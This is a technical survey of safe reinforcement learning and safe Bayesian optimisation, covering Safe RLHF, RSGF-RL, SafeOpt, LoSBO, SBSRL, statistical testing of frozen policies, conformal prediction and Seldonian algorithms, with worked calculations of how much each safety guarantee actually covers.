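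Developers can use the same penalty method to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF in 2023 to separate helpfulness from harmlessness. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) describes how Safe RLHF works. Annotators compare the same answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also label answers as harmful (+1) or harmless (−1). One network learns to score helpfulness, and another, the cost model, learns to score harm. Training then maximises the expected helpfulness score while limiting the expected harm score.

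This constraint limits the average score, so harmless answers can offset harmful ones. If the cost model reproduced the labels exactly, a limit of zero would allow half of all answers to be harmful. Keeping harmful answers to 1% would require a limit of −0.98. When scores vary in size, a limit on their average no longer determines what share of answers can be harmful.

The cost model's score may also be wrong. Harmful answers that it scores as harmless don't count against the limit, so training doesn't discourage them and will reinforce them if they score well on helpfulness. Liu and colleagues list several known weaknesses of learned reward and cost models, including errors in both models and a shift in the distribution of answers as the language model changes. Even a perfect optimiser would guarantee only that the average score from the cost model stays within the limit.

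Liu and colleagues propose two algorithms that skip the learned scores and use human comparisons directly in each update. They prove convergence to the best policy at a stated rate, which they say the original Safe RLHF algorithm lacked. The proof requires a known formula for turning score differences into preference probabilities. Under the common logistic model, for instance, an answer that people prefer to another 73% of the time has a score 1 higher. The proof also requires a policy class that can represent every possible policy, for example with a separate parameter for each state and action. For a language model, the state includes the whole conversation so far, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens already allows 125 trillion possible texts of three tokens.

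### A humanoid and a drone

Mestres and colleagues designed an algorithm, RSGF-RL, to keep policies safe throughout training and not just at the end. Let V₁(θ) be the constraint value for a policy with weights θ, which must be at most zero. The algorithm chooses the direction ξ closest to the one that improves the reward, subject to

αV₁ + ∇V₁ · ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0.

The first two terms allow the constraint value to rise only in proportion to the remaining slack. The third leaves a margin for curvature, which a linear prediction would miss. With exact values and a small enough step size h, the next constraint value is at most (1 − αh)V₁, so a safe policy stays safe and an unsafe one gradually becomes safer.

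With estimates from sampled runs, Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a policy that starts safe exceeds the limit by at most

bias in V₁ + e + (bias in the gradient + e)² / (2α(β − Lh)).

Here e is the permitted sampling error and L limits how fast the gradient of V₁ can change. The guarantee covers every update, but the number of runs it requires grows with the number of weights and with 1/e².

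With the humanoid settings, the code falls far short of these conditions. At α = 0.00002 and β = 1, the theorem multiplies the squared gradient error by at least 25,000. Even without bias, guaranteeing an excess of at most 1 requires e to be at most about 0.006. The squatting policy has more than 160,000 weights. If every component of a sampled gradient lies between −1 and 1, the theorem requires more than 200 billion runs per update for 99% confidence over the whole training. The experiment used 4,096 simulated robots for 24 steps each. Even an excess of 1 would be far too large, because the constraint permits a discounted violation of only about 0.02.

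The theorem provides only a weak guarantee for a humanoid that starts out unsafe. With h = 0.5, each update multiplies the bound on the initial violation by 0.99999, so 94% of it would remain after the roughly 6,000 updates used for squatting. For the drone, α and h are large enough for the initial violation to become negligible during training.

The policies did far better than these bounds suggest. Mestres and colleagues trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk, squat and crawl in simulation, then ran the policies on the real robot without further training. While walking, the robot had to keep its base at least 0.67 metres high, limit its tilt and stay balanced over its feet. In all three tasks, policies trained with RSGF-RL broke the safety rules much less often than those trained with ordinary PPO. In squatting, RSGF-RL was safer than both CPO and PPO with an adjusted penalty, and it earned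 more reward than CPO and about as much as the penalty method. A small Crazyflie drone also learned to fly to changing targets while avoiding obstacles, some of which moved towards it, and it avoided obstacles in real flights too.

Ordinary PPO with a well-chosen fixed penalty did about as well at squatting, but the right penalty weight depended heavily on the task. RSGF-RL has no penalty weight, and its settings needed little tuning for the drone.

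Mestres and colleagues acknowledge a gap between their theory and their experiments. They used fewer runs than the theorem requires and did not meet its condition on the step size. Their estimates were biased by learned value functions, several optimisation steps on the same data and a gradient that leaves out part of the discounting, and they have no tight bound on these biases. They also lowered the crawling task's height limit from 0.3 to 0.2 metres during training, but the theorem covers only updates made under the same limit. Their pseudocode adds another bias by summing future costs only to the end of each 24-step segment, about half a second of a ten-second episode.

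Discounting weakens the guarantee further. For the drone, which makes 1,000 decisions per episode at γ = 0.99, the bound εκ(γ) from the previous section is about 115, so it guarantees nothing. The evidence that these policies are safe therefore comes entirely from the simulations and the robot trials.

### Benchmark results

In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards and a separate cost signal. Belouadah and colleagues cite its results as evidence that simple penalty-based methods can match or beat more elaborate updates like CPO's. Later benchmarks also focused on robots.

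Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeOR-Gym*, tested eight algorithms on industrial planning problems instead. Their main comparison covers eight tasks, and an algorithm meets the safety requirement if its average cost over ten test episodes is at most 25. The table gives the average costs for CPO and for TRPO-Lagrangian, which combines a trust region with an adjusted penalty.

| Task | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | Algorithms within the limit, out of 8 |
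|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory management | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Maintenance scheduling | 29.6 | 19.9 | 1 |
| Maintenance with random failures | 7.9 | 21.4 | 2 |
| Switching power plants on and off | 5.6 | 9.2 | 5 |
| Grid batteries | 0.02 | 0.05 | 6 |
| Blending raw materials | 190 | 190 | 0 |
| Production scheduling | 71 | 71 | 0 |
| Production scheduling with assigned equipment | 71 | 71 | 0 |

Only 22 of the 64 combinations of algorithm and task met the limit, and eight of those were in the inventory task, where every algorithm had zero cost. TRPO-Lagrangian met the limit in the most tasks, five, followed by CPO with four. In the power-plant task, TRPO-Lagrangian also came within 11% of the lowest possible operating cost. Both algorithms met the limit in two other power-system tasks. All eight algorithms failed in the task of scheduling an air separation plant, where the lowest average cost was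 above 11,000.

Ramanujam and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to discrete decisions. A small change in an action can start a different sequence of tasks and suddenly break several rules. CPO's linear predictions assume that cost changes gradually, so they can fail even for a short step. Training results did not always predict test results either. In both maintenance tasks, two algorithms had test costs that differed from their final training costs by more than 100 and by more than 30%.

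Even a policy within the cost limit of 25 may violate constraints that a conventional solver would satisfy. CPO's average cost in the power-plant task was 5.6, so its schedules violated some operating constraints. Ramanujam and colleagues used the optimisation solver Gurobi to find the best possible schedule for the same problem with every constraint strictly enforced.

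## Safe exploration with learned models: error bands, function samples and neural ensembles

Constrained policy updates estimate costs from past runs, so they learn about a danger by encountering it. With a real machine or a patient, even the first violation may be unacceptable. Safe exploration methods therefore build a model of the unknown system from past measurements, put an error band around its predictions, and try only actions that would be safe anywhere within the band. Their guarantee depends on whether the band contains the system's true behavior.

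### Gaussian processes and SafeOpt

Suppose an engineer is tuning one setting x of a controller while the machine runs. Let f(x) be the machine's performance at x, and suppose any setting with f(x) below a threshold h could damage the machine. The engineer does not know f and can only take noisy measurements of it at the settings they try.

Gaussian process regression turns such measurements into predictions with error bands. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. Its kernel k(x, x′) sets the covariance between the values at two inputs, which usually falls as the inputs move apart. Given the measurements, a matrix formula gives a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every input. Suppose f has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 everywhere before any measurement, the noise has standard deviation 0.1, and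 the engineer measures a value of 1 at one setting. The prediction there becomes 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.10. At a second setting, whose value has a correlation of 0.9 with the first, the prediction becomes 0.89 with a standard deviation of 0.44.

Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt in 2015 to search for the best setting without trying an unsafe one. It starts from at least one setting known to be safe and computes the lower edge of the error band, μ(x) − Wσ(x), where W is the width multiplier. In a popular variant, a setting counts as safe if this lower edge is at least h. The original version also uses a known limit L on the slope of f, and adds a new setting to the safe set if the lower edge at a nearby safe setting is far enough above h. Among the settings classified as safe, SafeOpt measures the most uncertain one that could be the best or enlarge the safe set.

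The multiplier W determines which settings the engineer may try. With h = 0 and W = 2, the lower edge at the second setting is 0.001, just enough to count as safe. With W = 3, it is −0.44, so the setting no longer counts as safe.

### The multiplier in the theorem

A multiplier of 2 resembles the familiar 95% interval, but that interval covers one input at a time and assumes that f is a random draw from the Gaussian process. SafeOpt needs a band that contains one fixed, unknown function at every input and every step. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give the multiplier that most analyses now use:

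W_t = B + R√(2(I_{t−1} + 1 + ln(1/β))).

Here R measures the size of the noise, and I_{t−1} is the most information that t − 1 measurements could provide about f. With this multiplier, the band contains f at every input and every step with probability at least 1 − β over the noise. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) state in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* that, with probability at least 1 − β, SafeOpt with a similar multiplier never tries an unsafe input. The permitted share of violations is therefore zero, and β bounds the probability of any violation.

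The difficult quantity is B, a known upper bound on the norm of f in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). This space consists of weighted sums of bumps, f(x) = Σ a_i k(x, x_i), and limits of such sums. The squared norm of a sum is Σ Σ a_i a_j k(x_i, x_j), which grows with the function's height and with how abruptly it changes. For a kernel with k(x, x) = 1, a single bump of height 1 has norm 1, but a function that falls from 1 to −1 between two inputs with a correlation of 0.99 has a norm of at least 14. Under the common squared exponential kernel, these inputs are about a seventh of a length scale apart, the length scale being roughly the distance over which function values change appreciably.

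W_t is at least B, however little noise there is. If the norm may be as large as 10, a multiplier of 2 is at most a fifth of what the theorem requires.

### What happens with a fixed multiplier

Fiedler and colleagues found that every implementation they knew of for SafeOpt and its variants used a heuristic value instead of the theorem's multiplier. Two papers from 2016 set the multiplier to 2, two later ones to 3, and one from 2023 to 4. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), their summary for control engineers, concludes that such implementations lose all theoretical safety guarantees. Tuning the multiplier by trial and error does not solve the problem, because SafeOpt is meant for situations where even one unsafe trial is unacceptable.

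To measure this effect, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions of one variable, each with norm 10. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements and checked whether a band with W = 2 contained the whole function. On average, the band failed for 27% of the data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 39 percentage points, so the band was reliable for some functions and nearly useless for others.

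A function can leave the band without causing an unsafe trial, for example where it is far above the threshold. Another experiment therefore ran the search itself 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. The versions with a norm bound used the type of multiplier in the theorem, with β = 0.01. The last column gives the value at each method's estimated best setting, as a share of the distance from the threshold to the true maximum.

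| Version | Runs that never got started | Runs with an unsafe trial, average | Runs with an unsafe trial, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Norm bound 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

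The paper's text emphasises the worst function, on which 2,862 of 10,000 runs with W = 2 tried an unsafe input. The average of about 4% better describes a typical case, but the theorem's 1% limit on risk applies to each function separately, and an engineer has only one function. In the second row, with a norm bound of 2.5, the average of 0.859% is below the 1% target, so a benchmark that reported only averages would have missed that the risk for one function was more than 13 times the target.

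### Two repairs

The first repair, which Fiedler and colleagues call Real-β-SafeOpt, is to compute a valid multiplier and use it. It replaces the maximum information gain, which can be difficult to evaluate, with a quantity computed from the inputs actually measured. For a nominal noise variance λ below 1, the multiplier is

W_t = B + (R/√λ)·√(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/β)),

where K is the matrix of kernel values between the measured inputs and I is now the identity matrix. For the single measurement in the tuning example, with B = 10, λ = 0.01, R = 0.1 and β = 0.01, this gives W = 10 + 3.7 = 13.7.

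This also explains why nearly a third of the runs with the correct norm bound never got started. After one measurement with a noise of 0.1, the standard deviation at that setting is about 0.10, so the band extends 1.37 to either side. The engineer would have to measure about 1.4 for the band alone to show that the true value there is above zero. With B = 20, the measurement would have to be about 2.4.

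Real-β-SafeOpt keeps the theorem's guarantee but still depends on its assumptions. The kernel, including its length scale, must suit the function. When Fiedler and colleagues gave the method a length scale four times too long, it tried unsafe inputs again. Most importantly, the engineer must know B, and Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive it from realistic engineering knowledge except in trivial cases. Choosing a very high value is impractical, as the fourth row of the table shows, and it is unclear what would count as very high.

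The second repair, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), takes the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. It needs a limit L on how fast f can change and a limit E on the size of the noise. After measuring a value y at setting x_t, it adds a new setting x to the safe set if

y − E − L·|x − x_t| ≥ h.

The guarantee holds because the true value at x_t is at least y − E, and f can fall by at most L·|x − x_t| between x_t and x. With h = 0, y = 1, E = 0.1 and L = 3, every setting within 0.3 of x_t is safe. The guarantee is deterministic, so there is no β. The Gaussian process is used only to choose which safe setting to measure next, and the engineer can tune its multiplier freely. LoSBO used W = 2 in the experiments and still performed best, because an overconfident band can no longer lead to an unsafe trial.

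LoSBO's guarantee fails if L or E is too low. If the slope in the example can reach 4 instead of 3, performance at the edge of the supposedly safe region could be as low as −0.3. Normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so an engineer who sets E to three standard deviations has a 2.7% chance that at least one of 20 measurements is too high by more than E, and the guarantee becomes probabilistic again. In the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues knew the noise limit and doubled it. They calculated L from the true function and added 10%, which nobody can do with an unknown machine. Their zero violations therefore confirm the proof but do not show how easy it is to find L in practice. In the 2025 summary, they suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and leave engineers to judge each case.

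LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's theorem that the search will eventually find the best setting it can safely reach. Like SafeOpt, it searches a grid, which becomes impractical with more than about three inputs. A variant, LoS-GP-UCB, avoids the grid by searching the safe balls around measured points. Fiedler and colleagues tested it on functions with up to ten inputs.

### Later replies

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that the Lipschitz constant L is also unknown, and that estimating it is about as hard as estimating the RKHS norm. It proposes a search that overestimates the norm from data and proves a safety theorem for the whole algorithm. Fiedler and colleagues had rejected estimating L from data because the measurements needed must themselves be safe, and this problem also applies to estimating the norm.

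Data alone cannot provide an upper bound on either quantity. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) explains that the smallest-norm curve through exact measurements never has a larger norm than the true function, so finite data generally give only an underestimate. A narrow dip between two measurements could raise the true norm without changing any measured value. Any method that extrapolates an upper bound from the data must therefore assume something that rules out such dips. The 2026 paper estimates the norm from how quickly the approximation error shrinks as measurements accumulate.

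Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, remove the grid and the separate smoothness setting. Their method measures the safe inputs that give the most information about whether other inputs are safe, and they prove that, with high probability, it tries only safe inputs. It determines safety from the Gaussian process alone, so it does not need LoSBO's Lipschitz constant, but it again depends on a valid error band.

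Zhang and colleagues instead give up the aim of having no unsafe trials. Their method, Safe-BOCP, uses online conformal prediction, which adjusts error bands according to how often they have recently been wrong. It keeps a score Δ that rises after an unsafe trial and falls slightly after a safe one:

Δ ← Δ + η(error − α′),

where the error is 1 for an unsafe trial and 0 for a safe one, η is a step size, and α′ is set slightly below the permitted share of unsafe trials. The score determines the width multiplier. A score of 0.5 gives W = 0.67, a score of 0.95 gives W = 1.96, and a score of 1 or more makes W infinite. Only the settings known to be safe from the start then remain available, so the next trial is safe and the score falls again.

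This method bounds the share of unsafe trials for any constraint function, so the guarantee does not depend on choosing the right norm, kernel or Lipschitz constant. With 100 trials and a permitted share of 5%, at most five are unsafe. The bound is certain if the engineer can observe exactly whether each trial was safe. With noisy feedback, it holds with a chosen probability and requires a known limit on how often the noise is large. The permitted share cannot be zero, so the method is better suited to searches where failures only cost money than to those where a failure destroys the machine. The bound also covers only the trials as a group, so the setting the engineer finally adopts could still be unsafe.

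### From error bands to sampled dynamics

SafeOpt searches over a few settings of a controller. A reinforcement learner has to predict whole runs, in which an error at one step changes all later states. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, model the system as

next state = f*(state, action) + normal noise,

with one unknown function for each dimension of the state. To be certain that a policy is safe, the learner would have to find its highest expected cost over all functions f within the error bands. This is generally intractable, and earlier methods used heuristics or added pessimistic penalties.

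Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws M functions from the Gaussian process before learning starts and requires the policy to be safe in all of them. As data arrive, it clips each sampled function to the current error bands. If the bands are valid, clipping can only bring a sample closer to the truth. In every episode, the policy must satisfy

J_c(π, f^m) ≤ d − Δ_ζ for m = 1, …, M,

where J_c is the expected total cost of a run and d is the limit. The proof requires just one of the samples to lie within ζ of the true function at every state and action. The margin Δ_ζ covers the remaining difference.

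The required number of samples comes from *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025). The probability that a random function from the Gaussian process stays within ζ of its mean everywhere is e^{−φ(ζ)}, where φ is called the small-ball exponent. The true function may differ from the mean by a function of norm up to B, which lowers the probability of landing near it by a factor of at most e^{B²/2}. All n state dimensions have to match at once, so one sample is close enough with probability at least

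p = e^{−n(B²/2 + φ(ζ))}.

All M samples miss with probability at most (1 − p)^M. Lemma 2 of Vignola and colleagues sets this to at most β, which gives

M ≥ ln β / ln(1 − p).

For four state dimensions, a norm bound of 2 and a small-ball exponent of 3, p is e^{−20}, or about two in a billion. A failure probability β of 5% then requires about 1.45 billion sampled functions. The error bands can also fail with probability β, so the full safety theorem holds with probability at least 1 − 2β, or 90%. With a norm bound of 10, as in the SafeOpt experiments, Lemma 2 would require more than 10⁹² samples.

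Even an exponent of 3 is optimistic for long runs. The margin is

Δ_ζ = ζ√n · T²C/σ,

where T is the number of steps, C the largest cost per step and σ the standard deviation of the noise. For 100 steps, C = 1, σ = 0.1 and four dimensions, keeping the margin to 1 requires ζ = 0.000005. If the functions have a standard deviation of 1 before any data, a sample comes this close to its mean at a single state and action with a probability of only about four in a million. The exponent is therefore at least 12.4, and M is above 10²⁵. A larger ζ reduces M but soon uses up the whole cost limit.

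These samples resemble scenarios, but the scenario theorem would cover only systems drawn at random from the same distribution. Vignola and colleagues want a guarantee for one fixed system, so they need many more samples.

### Thirty samples, then five networks

Vignola and colleagues call the lemma's sample count a conservative worst case and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice; they used 30 in their Gaussian process experiments. With four state dimensions and β = 0.05, 30 samples satisfy the lemma only if B²/2 + φ(ζ) is at most 0.59. With the values from the example that required 1.45 billion samples, the lemma guarantees only about a six in 100 million chance that at least one of 30 samples is close enough.

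On the race car, the Gaussian process (GP) was too slow because its computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so an ensemble of five neural networks replaced it. Each network learns to predict the next state, and the learner treats their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Vignola and colleagues describe this version as an empirical heuristic that "does not inherit the GP theorems".

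| | Safety theorem | Gaussian process experiments | Race car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | functions sampled from a Gaussian process | Gaussian process, with a new draw at each step | neural networks |
| Number of models | 1.45 billion in the example | 30 | 5 |
| How the learner enforces the limit | exact solution | fixed penalty | adjusted penalty |
| Evidence of safety | proof, if B is known | simulations with five random seeds | 75 episodes for each of three seeds |

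The Gaussian process experiments differ from the theorem in two ways besides the number of samples. The main runs drew each transition separately, so the simulated system was not one consistent function, a case the proof does not cover. Also, a fixed penalty discourages violations but does not rule them out, as the section on penalties showed.

SBSRL nevertheless had no observed violations while learning to swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, and came close to the best possible reward. A version that applied the limit only to the average prediction violated the limit in both tasks. Vignola and colleagues compared three ways of sampling. Functions drawn once and then clipped, as in the theorem, produced no violations, and neither did the separate draws. Functions redrawn from the updated model in each episode produced small violations in the cart task.

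The car had to reach a target behind a stack of tyres while receiving 60 commands per second. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the limit of 15 allowed light contact with the tyres. The car's model had 45 inputs because it needed several past measurements to compensate for delays. Before online learning began, the researchers trained the networks on 25,000 transitions from a safe but mediocre policy. SBSRL then improved on that policy and stayed within the cost limit throughout, while a version that used only the average of the networks' cost estimates had higher costs. In simulated benchmarks with 25 runs per task, SBSRL also stayed within the limit in every episode and earned more reward than the other safe method.

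These comparisons are good evidence that checking several models is safer than checking their average. They are weaker evidence of how often five models would all miss a danger. Suppose the true system were one more random draw from the distribution that produced the five models. For a policy chosen in advance, the true cost would then exceed all five predictions with probability at most 1/6, or about 17%. With 30 models, the limit would be 1/31, or about 3%. The actual risk could be higher, because networks trained on the same data can share mistakes, and the learner selects policies that these particular networks predict to be safe.

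Even with enough samples and an exact solver, SBSRL would need the norm bound B, which Fiedler and colleagues consider unobtainable in practice, for every dimension of the state. It would also need at least one policy known to be safe for every system that the initial model allows. The theorem then guarantees that the expected cost stays within a limit in every episode, but Vignola and colleagues state that an individual run may exceed that limit.

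## Winning a guarantee back by testing the finished policy

The race car's five neural networks had no safety theorem behind them, but testing the finished policy could still have provided a guarantee. A tester only has to count how often the policy breaks the rule, which requires no kernel, norm bound or exact solver and works whichever heuristic produced the policy. The guarantee requires only that the policy stay frozen and that every test rollout be a fresh, independent draw from the conditions the policy will face in use. The car's 225 recorded episodes can't be used because the policy was still changing. If the researchers had frozen the last policy and run it 75 more times without a violation, they could have claimed with 95% confidence that it fails in at most 3.9% of runs.

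### How many clean runs a claim needs

Count a rollout as a failure if it breaks any rule at any step, and let V be the probability of a failure. If V is above ε, the policy gets through one run with probability below 1 − ε, and through n independent runs with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ. The tester wants this to be at most β, which requires

n ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = 0.001 and 95% confidence, this is −2.9957 divided by −0.0010005, so 2,995 clean runs are enough. For small ε the answer is close to 3/ε, which gives about 3 million runs at ε = 10⁻⁶. At one run a minute, the first test takes 50 hours and the second 5.7 years.

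The scenario theorem gives the same formula for a problem with one variable. Here it holds for a network with any number of weights, because the weights were chosen without using the test runs. It also covers the joint chance constraint over the whole run, without a union bound or discount factor. But it applies only to the frozen weights. Retraining with another random seed produces a different policy, which needs its own test.

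### When some runs fail

One failure in 2,995 runs doesn't make the test worthless, but it raises the bound. The Clopper–Pearson bound for k failures in n runs is the value p that solves

Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^{n−i} = β.

If the true failure probability were higher than p, the probability of seeing k or fewer failures would be below β. For k = 0, the equation reduces to the zero-failure rule. One failure in 2,995 runs gives p ≈ 0.00158, so the policy misses a target of 0.001. To allow one failure, a tester has to plan for 4,742 runs from the start.

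GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) use this bound in *CORE-RL* to help a buyer decide whether to accept a policy from a vendor who won't reveal how it works. To show a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence, the buyer needs 45 runs without a failure, 77 with one, 306 with ten, or 2,275 with a hundred. The last case takes so many runs because its observed failure rate, 4.4%, is hard to distinguish from 5%. They warn against the usual normal approximation, the Wald interval, which is unreliable when the observed failure rate is near zero. After ten runs without a failure, its upper limit is 0, although a policy that fails a quarter of the time has a 5.6% chance of producing the same result.

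*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) calls the Clopper–Pearson bound loose and says it may require more rollouts than necessary. But according to *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023), no bound can improve on it without adding its own randomness.

The definition of a failure can matter more than the choice of bound. GS and colleagues tested a policy for a simulated four-legged robot, trained with a limit of 25 on its average safety cost. They counted a run as a failure if the robot did not complete its task or its cost exceeded 100. Under small bounded disturbances, the upper bound on the failure rate averaged 3.2%. When they lowered the permitted cost per run to 25, matching the training limit on the average, the bound for the same policy rose to 79.5%.

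### Testing more than once

Suppose a team trains ten policies, tests each on 2,995 runs of its own, and releases one that passes. If all ten fail slightly more often than once in 1,000 runs, each has almost a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The union bound corrects for this by dividing β by ten, which raises the requirement from 2,995 to 5,296 clean runs per policy. For 1,000 policies, it would be 9,899. Picking the most promising policy on separate data and testing only that one on 2,995 runs takes fewer runs.

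The 95% in a valid test describes how reliably the test rejects a policy that breaks the limit, not how likely a policy that passes is to be safe. If 990 of 1,000 policies are just over the limit and the other ten never fail, about 50 unsafe policies and all ten safe ones will pass 2,995 runs, so five out of six approved policies will be unsafe.

GS and colleagues tested each policy under nine noise settings, with 10,000 runs per setting, and divided β by nine. In a car task, one policy failed in 4.6% of runs without noise. Its corrected bound was 5.1%, just above the 5% limit, so they rejected it. With a single uncorrected test, the bound would have been 4.9% and the policy would have passed. Their correction does not cover the choice among policies, so a buyer who tests four policies this way and keeps whichever passes has to divide β by 36.

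They also suggest adding runs only while the results look promising. The bound does not allow for this, because it assumes the tester fixed n in advance. Suppose the tester passes the policy if it has no failures in 45 runs, and otherwise continues to 77, 105 and 132 runs, passing it if it has at most one, two and three failures respectively. A policy that fails just over 5% of the time then has a nearly 20% chance of passing, instead of 10%. To keep the overall chance within β, the tester has to divide β among the planned stopping points.

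A team that retrains a policy after a failed test can't reuse the same test set. Suppose a policy fails in 30 of 2,995 recorded starting situations, and the team retrains it until it handles all 30. The new policy will pass a second test on those situations, but it may still fail in nearly 1% of new ones. The team therefore needs fresh runs for every attempt and has to divide β among the attempts. If it allows β/2 for the first, β/4 for the second and so on, the total never exceeds β. The first attempt then requires 3,688 runs without a failure, and each later attempt requires about 693 more than the one before, so the team can continue for as long as it can collect new runs.

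### Conformal prediction

A pass or fail verdict discards most of the information from a run. Conformal prediction instead uses the size of the errors to set a safety margin that a planner can apply.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) studies a car that must avoid a pedestrian. The planner predicts the pedestrian's path, records N real paths and measures the error of each, defined as its largest distance from the prediction. It sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as a radius r. With 1,000 paths and ε = 0.1, r is the 901st smallest error. The error of a new path is equally likely to take any rank among all N + 1, so the new path stays within r of the prediction with probability at least 1 − ε. If the car keeps its safety distance from the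 whole tube of radius r around the predicted path, it avoids a collision with at least the same probability.

This probability is taken over both the recorded paths and the new one, as is the single figure ε + β. To guarantee the level with separate confidence 1 − β, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues replace ε with ε − √(ln(1/β)/(2N)). For β = 0.05, the radius becomes the 939th smallest error, while an exact binomial calculation would need only about the 916th. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* shows that conformal prediction reduces to the Clopper–Pearson bound when the data are just passes and failures.

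Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use the records of an old, safe policy π₀ to decide how far a new policy may depart from it. Picking the boldest candidate that looks acceptable would favour those with underestimated risks, so they instead cap the new policy's probability of each action at c times the old policy's, and rescale the result to get a policy π. They estimate its risk by reweighting the old outcomes:

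E_π[loss] = E_π₀[loss · π(a | s)/π₀(a | s)].

If the old policy took an action 1% of the time and π takes it 10% of the time, each recorded instance of that action counts ten times. The method raises c step by step, allowing for the worst possible next outcome, and stops before the estimate exceeds the limit.

The theorem limits the expected loss, averaged over calibration sets, to the chosen level plus a term for how strongly c depends on any single record. It assumes that the mix of situations stays the same. The exact weights require too much computation, so the experiments used estimates that the theorem does not cover. In a sequence-design task, more than 80% of the uncontrolled policy's proposals soon broke the constraints, while the controlled versions kept that share near the chosen limits.

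### Barrier certificates from sampled runs

Unlike a failure rate, a barrier certificate shows where a policy is dangerous, because it marks out a region of states from which the policy is likely to stay safe. Neural certificates with sound bounds prove this for every state but need a model of the system. Mathiesen, Romao and colleagues (2024) relax this requirement in *A data-driven approach for safety quantification of non-linear stochastic systems*, which extends their earlier barrier method to general non-linear systems whose noise distribution is unknown. The number of noise samples needed grows only with ln(1/β). The user must still know the rest of the dynamics, and the noise must be additive and independent from step to step.

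Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, fit certificates to a policy's runs without a model of the dynamics. They train a policy on camera images, along with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers. They then record 1,000 runs and fit two linear functions of the compressed states, one marking out a strict safe region and the other a generous one. For each function, they count the runs that break its conditions and put the count into the scenario bound for discarded constraints, which gives a lower and an upper figure for the violation probability.

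The policy's safety is uncertain in the states between the two regions. In a second phase, the method generates such states, finds the starting positions that tend to lead to them, and continues training from those positions. It then computes new certificates for the new policy. At 99.9% confidence, the range narrowed from 11–41% to 9–18% for a four-legged robot, and from 21–48% to 10–15% for a pole balanced on a cart. The same amount of ordinary extra training gave 20–45% for the robot and 21–43% for the pole.

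The guarantee assumes that every starting state is safe, that the strict region lies inside the generous one, and that the sampled runs are representative of deployment. The last assumption is the most likely to fail, though Prashant and Easwaran call it trivial. The runs behind the second certificate must also start from the original mix of states, not from the positions selected for retraining. The range for the cart also looks too narrow. With 1,000 runs and a failure rate of 12%, Clopper–Pearson limits at this confidence are more than 6 percentage points apart, so a 5-point range must depend on the method's other assumptions for its extra precision.

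Sampling can also validate a function produced by an unreliable method. In *RKHS method for computing Koopman-based Lyapunov functions*, Bierwart and Mauroy (2026) approximate a function that identifies the states from which a system returns to rest, then check the approximation with scenario sampling.

### Algorithms that may return nothing

A developer can also build the test into the training algorithm. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, call such algorithms Seldonian, after a fictional character. The user chooses a measure g that is positive when behaviour is unacceptable, and the algorithm must satisfy

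P(g(returned solution) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − β,

where the probability is over the training data. The algorithm splits the data in two. It uses the first part to find a candidate that is likely to pass, and the second to compute an upper confidence bound on g. If this bound is above zero, it returns "No Solution Found".

Thomas and colleagues tried this on insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. They required that a new dosing policy not worsen low blood sugar, on average, compared with the existing policy. A standard algorithm that penalized low blood sugar in its objective still often returned policies that worsened it. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data. Because those data came from the existing policy, the algorithm could reject a dangerous policy without trying it.

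Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "quasi-Seldonian" if its guarantee relies on reasonable but false assumptions, such as averages being exactly normally distributed. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) classifies a method for safe tuning with Gaussian processes as quasi-Seldonian.

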